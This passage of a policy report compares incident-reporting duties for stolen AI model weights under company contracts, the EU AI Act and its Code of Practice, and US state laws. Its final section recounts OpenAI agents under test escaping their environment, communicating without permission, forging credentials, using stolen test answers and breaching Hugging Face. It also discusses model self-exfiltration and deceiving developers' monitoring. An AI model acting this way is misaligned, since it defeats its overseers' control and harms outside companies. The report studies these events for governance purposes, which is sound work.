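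xAI's wording is weaker still. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises its policy as saying that xAI "may" revoke accounts, shut down systems temporarily or notify authorities where warranted. The institute found no promise from Meta or OpenAI to notify governments, though OpenAI's framework has since supplied one of sorts.

In the survey, OpenAI said it can quickly withdraw a model update worldwide, and had recently done so when an update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering. This helps when a company's own service misbehaves, but it has no effect on a stolen copy. The most concrete answer came from Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distilling American models. By its own account, Z.ai has a round-the-clock duty roster, a named incident commander, and a 24-hour communication protocol with relevant government agencies. It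 did not specify whether the protocol covers stolen weights.

Many more companies have promised to prevent theft, but that promise doesn't commit them to telling anyone when a theft happens. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers policies from twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. It lists measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights among the elements these policies share.

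The table sets out the terms for partners first, followed by what companies have said about notifying governments.

| Company and document | Trigger | Clock | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, professional services | Actual or reasonably suspected compromise of data or systems | 24 hours from awareness | Whatever OpenAI needs for its own notices, if reasonably available | OpenAI |
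| OpenAI, suppliers | Actual or suspected compromise of OpenAI's data on suppliers' systems | 48 hours from awareness | Details that data protection law requires, where possible | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, inbound services | "Security incident", undefined | 48 hours from discovery | Information affected, time, circumstances, measures, contacts | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, partner network | Confirmed incident affecting confidential information | 72 hours from awareness | None specified | Anthropic |
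| Anthropic, individual consultants | Unauthorised use or disclosure | "Promptly" | None specified | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, business customers | Belief that the account is compromised | "Promptly" | None specified | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Incident that the law makes reportable | The law's deadline | "Relevant information" from the investigation | "Appropriate authorities" |
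| Anthropic, policy quoted by the Future of Life Institute | Model needs stronger protection | None quoted | None quoted | A US government entity |
| Google DeepMind, policy quoted by the Future of Life Institute | Dangerous capability with unmitigated risk | None quoted | "Relevant information" | Government authorities |
| xAI, policy summarised by the Future of Life Institute | "Where warranted" | None given | None given | Authorities |
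| Meta, as of November 2025 | No promise found by the Future of Life Institute | – | – | – |

### Warnings between competitors

AI developers could still warn each other if a government is slow to pass on a warning or a supplier's contract forbids the supplier to warn anyone else. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI, threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

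A theft of weights would fit the second subject, and the software flaw the thief used would fit the first. SecureWorld's complaint that competing laboratories have no established way to share what they know about distillation therefore seems a little too strong. But the institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. It is not evident whether members are required or only allowed to share a threat, or how soon. The institute also found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with the rest of the industry.

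Developers have commercial reasons not to tell each other about a theft. A company that warns three competitors reveals that its security failed and that a copy of its best model may be for sale. It may also worry that one of them will tell its customers. But the four companies share suppliers, and the next warning might be about a flaw in a cloud provider they all use.

Anthropic's proposal to lawmakers would create channels for developers to report distillation attacks to each other and to the government. For stolen weights, it provides only for reports to the government.

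## The European Union's five-day rule for stolen weights

Anthropic has proposed that American developers report a theft of weights within 15 days. The European Union already has a five-day deadline, but it is part of a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act, the law behind the code, requires developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm that follows. If a thief has copied weights but not yet used them, nobody may have been harmed, so the law alone may not require a report.

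### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. Two of its duties, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, matter for stolen weights. A developer must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. It must also give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

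The official definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

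That was the wording in May 2026. The EU amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so anyone relying on the exact words should check the current text.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta's LLaMA was well below that. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and Meta trained the largest LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens:

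6 × 65 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.4 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

This is about an eighteenth of the threshold. Miqu, which Mistral retrained from a model of similar size, was probably below it too, and NovelAI's model only made images. Even if Article 55 had existed at the time, it probably would not have applied to any of the three leaks. It is more likely to apply to today's frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

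### Four deadlines

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, is a set of promises on reporting. The deadline for the initial report depends on the consequences of the model's involvement.

| Deadline | Event | Nearest match in the Act's definition |
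|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | (b) |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | None |
| 10 days | Death of a person | (a) |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | (a), (c) and (d) |

The five-day category covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out.

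A developer has twice as long to report a death as a theft. The drafters gave no reason in the chapter, but a sensible one is that working out whether a model contributed to someone's death can take a while, and an early warning about stolen weights may still prevent harm.

The chapter's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Opening the files without copying them therefore counts as exfiltration if an intruder does it. It is not known whether the intruder at Fireworks AI copied the weights, but under this definition the answer would not affect the duty to report.

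The definition fits an insider leak less well. The employee who posted Miqu may have had permission to use the model, so a lawyer could argue that he was not an "unauthorised actor", though the stronger argument is that nobody had authorised him to publish it. The chapter also uses the word "including" before its examples, so the list isn't complete, and a serious leak could count as a cybersecurity breach even if it isn't exfiltration.

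### When the five days start

The five days start when the developer becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If the developer has found an intruder on its network but nothing yet connects the intruder to a model, the five days haven't started. Suppose a developer finds an intruder on Monday, and on Thursday it learns from its logs that the intruder probably opened the folder holding the weights. The report would be due the following Tuesday.

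Even without proof, the developer must report if it "suspect[s] with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to the breach. The drafting is slightly awkward, because a company that only suspects its model's involvement could claim that it isn't yet aware of that involvement. That reading would leave a suspected theft with no deadline, which can't be what the drafters wanted.

The deadline is almost certainly in calendar days, since the chapter uses "business days" elsewhere. It has one exception, for "exceptional circumstances", which the drafters did not define. A developer could try to use it during a chaotic investigation. But most thefts of frontier weights would be exceptional for the company, and the exception can't sensibly cover all of them.

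If one of OpenAI's suppliers first takes its full 48 hours, the AI Office may hear a week after the supplier did.

### What the first report must contain

The initial report has seven required items. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for a theft.

| Required item | Example for stolen weights |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or the best approximations | When the intruder got in and when the copying stopped |
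| 2. The resulting harm, and the victim or affected group | No known harm so far |
| 3. The chain of events that led to the incident | A stolen password, the server it opened, a large transfer |
| 4. The model involved | Its name and version |
| 5. A description of the material that sets out the model's involvement | Access logs and network records |
| 6. What the developer has done or intends to do, if anything | Passwords revoked, servers isolated, takedown requests sent |
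| 7. What the developer recommends that the authorities do, if anything | Warn operators of power grids; ask another government to seize a server |

The developer reports all this to the best of its knowledge. It must state in the report anything it doesn't yet know, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline. It may redact information only where other EU law requires the redaction, not because a detail is embarrassing. The AI Office must treat the report as confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

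The developer can add two more items once it has the information, but must include them in the final report. One is a root cause analysis, including the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed. The other is any connected pattern the developer found while monitoring the model after release, such as a series of near misses.

The list was plainly written with a misbehaving model in mind. When someone uses a password to steal weights, there may be no outputs to analyse. Like Anthropic's list for contractors, it also omits practical facts such as whether the way in is still open. A developer can and should include these under the chain of events without being asked.

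### Updates and the end of an incident

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after resolution.

It's unclear when a theft of weights is resolved, because the developer can't get the copy back. Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to "rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer could close the route the thief used, warn the authorities, judge that it can do no more, and stop sending updates while the thief still has a working model. The duty to update should continue until the developer has good evidence that the copies are gone or that the model is too outdated to matter.

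Developers must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. But the requirement covers information gathered for incident reporting, so it won't preserve ordinary access logs that a partner deletes before anyone notices the theft. The drafters noted that evidence may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of an incident, and concluded that developers need a way to record relevant information beforehand.

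### The Commission's form

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) adds that the template was released in PDF and Word formats and that the Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent.

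The law firm act legal remarks in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the form lacks one. The developer should write the status and date at the top of each report, so that an official who receives three on the same theft knows which is the latest.

Sending the form is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code includes the same principle, though act legal doubts it will hold in practice. The report may well show that the developer's security was poor, and the Act separately requires adequate security. But a developer that concealed a theft would be in a much worse position if the Commission found out.

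### Weights stolen, nobody hurt yet

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a released frontier model on 1 March, the developer finds out the same day, and nobody has seen the copy in use by 6 March. Under the Act's definition, the incident must lead to one of the four listed harms. The closest is serious harm to property, since the weights may be worth billions and lose value once a rival or criminal has them.

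That argument is weak because the developer still has its files, and a break-in at a server is hardly an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". Recital 115 of the AI Act, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the law, weakens the argument further. It says the reporting duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". It lists model theft and accidental leakage separately, among the things that cybersecurity should guard against, so lawmakers had considered theft and apparently saw it as something to prevent.

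The Act alone therefore probably doesn't require a report on 6 March. It might if the thief also took users' personal data, because that could breach rules protecting a fundamental right. Otherwise the duty would begin only when someone used the stolen model to cause serious harm, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

The Code is much better on this point because its five-day category covers exfiltration without mentioning later harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also lists exfiltration of weights among the Code's serious incidents. But a developer reluctant to report a theft would have two arguments.

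The deadline seems to cover theft by an outsider, although a provider could object that it applies when the involvement of its model "led to" the breach. A model stored on a server when a thief arrives arguably hasn't led to the breach in the way that a model that helps a hacker break in has. But the glossary expressly includes access by an "unauthorised actor", and requiring a report when a model copies itself but not when a spy copies it would be strange, since the chapter calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to manage systemic risk.

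The other argument is harder to dismiss. The glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, and the Act defines "serious incident". The developer could argue that Commitment 9 covers only serious incidents, that a theft without harm isn't one, and that the five-day deadline only shortens the reporting time for thefts that have already caused harm.

The five-day category would then add very little, because critical infrastructure failures, deaths and other serious harms all have deadlines of their own. The drafters more likely meant exfiltration to be reportable in itself. But a company's lawyers could credibly argue otherwise, which is a flaw in the text.

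The Commission could settle the matter by issuing guidance. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but expressly excludes reports under Article 55. Adding the theft of weights to the Act's definition of a serious incident would be a firmer solution, since guidance can do little to broaden a statute.

### Models still in training

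A thief may prefer a developer's next model to the one the developer already sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so the weights that OpenAI is training on CoreWeave's machines may not yet fall under that definition.

There is a decent argument that the reporting duty also covers models before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the development of a model, and the recital calls for cybersecurity along the entire lifecycle. Signatories to the Code also promise to report incidents along the whole lifecycle, and the chapter's opening principles include development before release. But the Code takes its definition of a general-purpose model from the Act, so the exclusion could apply to the Code too.

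A developer that reported only thefts of released models would leave out the most dangerous cases. A model still in training may have had no safety training, so a thief would have no refusals to remove.

### Who has signed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains Commitment 9, so the five-day rule still applies to xAI. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

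Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code went far beyond the scope of the Act. He has a point about stolen weights, since the Act contains no five-day deadline and probably doesn't cover a theft that causes no harm, but the best reason to have the Code is that it fills these gaps.

A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". If someone stole Meta's weights and used them to kill a person, Meta would have to report "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. The Commission could use the Code's deadlines to judge whether a delay was undue, but Meta could dispute that in court.

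CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. Under the Act, only companies that follow such a standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they comply. CSET slightly overstates the Code's effect when it says that adherence also gives this presumption.

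### Warnings from customers and suppliers

Signatories promise to make it easier for downstream firms (companies that modify the model or build products on it), users and other third parties to report incidents to them or to the authorities. The developer must tell these groups about direct reporting channels "if available", which allows for a developer that hasn't set one up. It must also look for incidents itself in police reports, the press, social media, research papers and incident databases. Monitoring 4chan, where Meta's LLaMA weights were leaked in March 2023, is roughly the kind of search the Code now requires.

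This promise conflicts with OpenAI's rule against subcontractors telling regulators about incidents on their own initiative. The rule allows reports that the law requires, but the Code is not a law. OpenAI could remove the conflict by adding an exception for reports to the AI Office.

Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can also use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The inbox accepts reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. A company that builds products on someone else's model can also file a formal complaint if it suspects the developer has breached Article 55. Members of the public can't use the general complaints form for this, because the form doesn't cover the duties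 of general-purpose model developers.

Commitment 9 does not require developers to warn customers, other companies that hold the same weights, or the public. If an intruder stole a developer's model through a shared cloud provider, the developer could comply by telling only the authorities. The provider's other customers would then depend on officials to warn them in time.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

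The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. A recall wouldn't affect a stolen copy, but the Commission could use a request for information to ask a developer whether anyone has taken its weights. The Act allows fines for misleading answers even where the developer had no duty to report the theft.

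Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the Act as amended in July 2026, still gives those figures. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million.

These fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, so if a signatory missed the five-day deadline for a theft that had harmed nobody, the Commission would have to argue that the Act itself required the report or that the developer's security had been inadequate. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

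### Reports and enforcement so far

None of the reports known to have reached the AI Office concerns stolen weights. OpenAI told the office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but might not cover future ones.

OpenAI did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). In one, its agents used a German website as a message board. In the other, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew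 about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the reporting duty narrowly. That seems plausible, although an attempt that achieved nothing might only be a near miss, which a developer includes in a later report if it is part of a pattern. OpenAI would find it much harder to leave out a theft, because the Code explicitly lists exfiltration of weights.

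News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German website. On 7 September, EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report, and connected that report to the website. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the website incident, so Regnier was probably referring to the report on Hugging Face.

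The Commission has also sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, as Regnier confirmed on 1 September. It doesn't appear to have fined a developer under the new powers yet.

Regnier declined to say when OpenAI's report arrived. The Code's five-day category also covers cyberattacks, so the date would show whether OpenAI had met the deadline. For each report, the Commission could publish when the company learned of the incident and when the report arrived, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

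## State laws in the United States and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". These laws bind every company they cover, unlike the European code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. But under the state laws, a developer generally has to report stolen weights only after someone has died or been hurt.

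### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the European one and about 180 times what Meta used to train the largest LLaMA, so the law would not have covered the LLaMA leak.

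A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

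A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

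### Stolen weights before anyone is hurt

In the previous section's example, a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March, and the European code calls for a report by 6 March. In California, the developer would not have to report the theft yet.

Suppose criminals then use the copy to attack a hospital on 10 May and a patient is injured. The theft has become a critical safety incident, but the developer's deadline runs from the day it discovers this. If investigators first connect the attack to the stolen model on 1 July, the report is due on 16 July, 137 days after the theft. The developer may never learn of the connection. A developer that doesn't try to find out what happened to its model is less likely to discover an injury and so less likely to owe a report.

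SB 53's 24-hour deadline for emergencies applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that hasn't hurt anyone isn't yet a critical safety incident, however dangerous the thief is. Read literally, SB 53 would not require a developer to report that a terrorist group had stolen its model and planned to use it tomorrow. Almost any company would call the police anyway, but the law should not depend on companies doing so voluntarily.

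Property damage rarely makes a theft reportable either. If a thief used the stolen model to do $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the damage would be below the $1 billion threshold. Even $2 billion of damage from a cyberattack might not be enough if the thief directed the attack personally, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight. A fall in the developer's share value doesn't count as property damage.

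The law may cover a model that copies out its own weights more easily than a human who steals them. If the model deceived its developer to do so, the deception category could apply even without any injury, but that category would not cover a burglar who took the same files.

### Who receives the report, and what it contains

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. The developer must still send its report to the Office of Emergency Services afterwards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for California's legislators.

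The report has only four required items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could fit all this into a paragraph, whereas a report under the European code should cover seven items. In California, a developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to do so or file a final report.

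Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A cloud engineer who suspects a theft could report it this way, but his employer might not be able to. Meta's contract with CoreWeave, for example, bars CoreWeave from telling regulators about an incident unless the law requires it, and SB 53 allows outsiders to report but doesn't require them to.

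The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Other developers and cloud customers aren't on that list. If a report revealed that a thief had entered through a flaw in a shared cloud platform, the quickest lawful way to warn the platform's other customers might be through a federal agency. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

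### Penalties, and promises a developer can make binding

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

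California's $1 million penalty equals about 53 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The same company could face a fine of about $300 million under the EU's AI Act. A developer that wanted to hide a theft would worry more about its reputation than about California's penalty.

The law's rules on safety frameworks are more promising. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for breaking it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the commitments in such a framework as legally binding. A developer could therefore promise in its framework to report any theft of weights within 48 hours, whether or not anyone had been hurt, and California could penalise it for missing the deadline.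 OpenAI instead promises in its framework to meet whatever deadlines the law sets.

SB 53 also limits what a developer can say after a theft it hasn't reported. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could stay silent about the theft, but it would risk breaking this rule if it assured the public that its most dangerous model was secure.

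A developer's employees may be able to report a danger even if the company does not. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. That definition covers risk from how a developer stores a model, so careless storage of dangerous weights could qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, although contractors and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to notice a breach of weights.

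### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen describe the amended act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, though it requires more detail in developers' safety frameworks.

Illinois has its own law, SB 315. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The injury requirement for stolen weights therefore applies in all of them. In the hospital example, New York's rule would move the report from 16 July to about 4 July. Because that is still four months after the theft, changing the trigger would save far more time than shortening the deadline.

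States that use the same definition can still set different reporting requirements, as New York's deadline shows. A developer that operates in several states would do best to prepare one report that meets the earliest deadline and send it to every state concerned.

### How the injury requirement got into the law

Earlier bills were stricter about theft. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, treated the theft, inadvertent release or escape of a covered model's weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 took a similar approach.

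Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and because it applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings. In the parts of his message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he didn't object to reporting stolen weights. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

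Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, later introduced the much narrower SB 53. Amendments narrowed it again to meet opponents' concerns. According to the committee, one change limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee doesn't name the categories, but they are probably incidents involving model weights and loss of control, since the definitions of both now require an injury. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

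SB 53's whistleblower section contains a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not affect what the company must report. It may be left over from an earlier draft, but it shows that lawmakers had a broader definition available.

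The final trigger fits badly with the stated purpose of SB 53. In the law's opening findings, the legislature calls for timely reports of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a stolen frontier model is an emerging risk as soon as the thief has it.

### The arguments for and against a high bar

Three industry groups objected to SB 53's reporting rules: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. They told legislators that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

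The report needs only a short statement that the developer can amend later, not the results of an investigation, so the complaint about missing facts isn't fair. A 60-day right to correct mistakes would be reasonable for a wrong date, but if it also covered failure to report, a developer could wait two months to report a theft without penalty.

The risk of leaks is a better argument. The industry groups warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to steal the risk assessments that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports could be equally attractive targets, because a thief might learn from them how an earlier thief got in. SB 53 requires the office to let only staff who need them see reports about internal use of models, but it doesn't clearly give the same protection to a report about the theft of a released model. The state could extend that protection,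 and developers could leave out of a first report any technical details that officials don't yet need.

A low bar could also produce many trivial reports. "Unauthorized access" might include an engineer who opens the wrong folder and closes it again. If officials received hundreds of such reports, they might overlook the one from a company that had lost its best model. Excluding harmless access would reduce this risk, and there is little reason to exclude confirmed copying, which should be rare. A sensible rule would cover every known exfiltration of secret weights and any unauthorized access after which the developer can't rule out copying.

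Arnold and Llerena argue that officials would learn little that they and the public didn't already know from a law that only covers incidents causing massive damage or loss of life. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They think state laws can cover more kinds of incident because the reports require so little information, while more demanding disclosures could be limited to fewer kinds.

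They also object that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether it meets the legal test, even though reporting is meant to bring such information to light. This problem is especially serious for stolen weights, because nobody knows on the first day whether the thief will hurt anyone, and that is when officials could still act.

Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden on developers by letting them send a simple notice first and a full report once the incident is over or when officials ask for it. They would relax deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and keep rapid reporting for the most severe. A theft of frontier weights should usually count among the most severe, since other companies may be exposed to the same thief.

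Industry groups also wanted SB 53 to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. That is reasonable for models a company has deliberately published, but stolen weights would need an exception. A thief would probably modify the model at once to remove its refusals, and that alone might end the developer's duty to report what happened next.

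### The Hugging Face breach in July 2026

The first prominent test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download AI models. Nobody has reported a theft of frontier model weights in the breach, but the case is relevant because a newly discovered theft of weights would also be a serious security failure that had apparently injured nobody.

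OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supplies most of the dates in this table.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage that the agents had caused |
| 11 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Probably 13 to 15 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
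| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it publicly |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report |

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had already told law enforcement but didn't know whose AI model was behind the attack. It learned this from OpenAI ten days after the agents first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun investigating by then.

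The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI's first statement omitted what data the agents had accessed and how long they had been inside before anyone noticed. OpenAI added details on 28 July, including that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The full technical report came 36 days after the first statement.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it to California

In July, before the technical report appeared, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the state laws. Three of the four categories require actual harm on a scale or of a kind that the breach didn't cause. They examined each part of the definition of the fourth category, deception by a model.

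**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks like deception, but they may just have used every means available to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena noted that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI's August account makes deception easier to argue. In it, OpenAI says that the agents forged administrator credentials and communicated through channels they weren't supposed to have. Forging a credential is close to the ordinary meaning of deception, even if the agents fooled a computer system and not a person. OpenAI could reply that hackers routinely forge credentials and that the agents were trying to gain access, not specifically to mislead their developer.

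The definition covers only behaviour outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a test, so OpenAI might claim the exception. Arnold and Llerena think the behaviour arguably still meets this part of the definition, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as the two knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. That seems right, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost anything an agent did during a test.

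**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They add that most improvements in AI increase the harm an agent could do if it went wrong, and that the law can't sensibly treat each one as an incident.

But there is a good argument that the incident did demonstrate a material increase in risk. The legal test is whether the model's conduct demonstrates an increased risk, so the harm doesn't have to have happened. The agents also evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, both of which are described in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. That public statement would be hard to reconcile with telling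 the attorney general that the incident had demonstrated no material increase in risk.

The August facts make a duty to report look more likely than it did in July, but a court could still decide either way. The law would help even less if a human intruder had quietly copied the same model's weights and nobody had been hurt, because no one could argue that the model had deceived anyone.

OpenAI's public replies didn't settle the legal question. Sam Altman called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay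 or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

OpenAI didn't mention a report to California in its July disclosure. It may still have filed one, since such a report would be confidential and OpenAI had no obligation to announce it.

### Which day counts as discovery

If California's law did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says the managers who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the activity another team had seen in May.

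The table shows how much the choice of date matters. It includes New York's deadline for comparison, although the RAISE Act wasn't yet in force.

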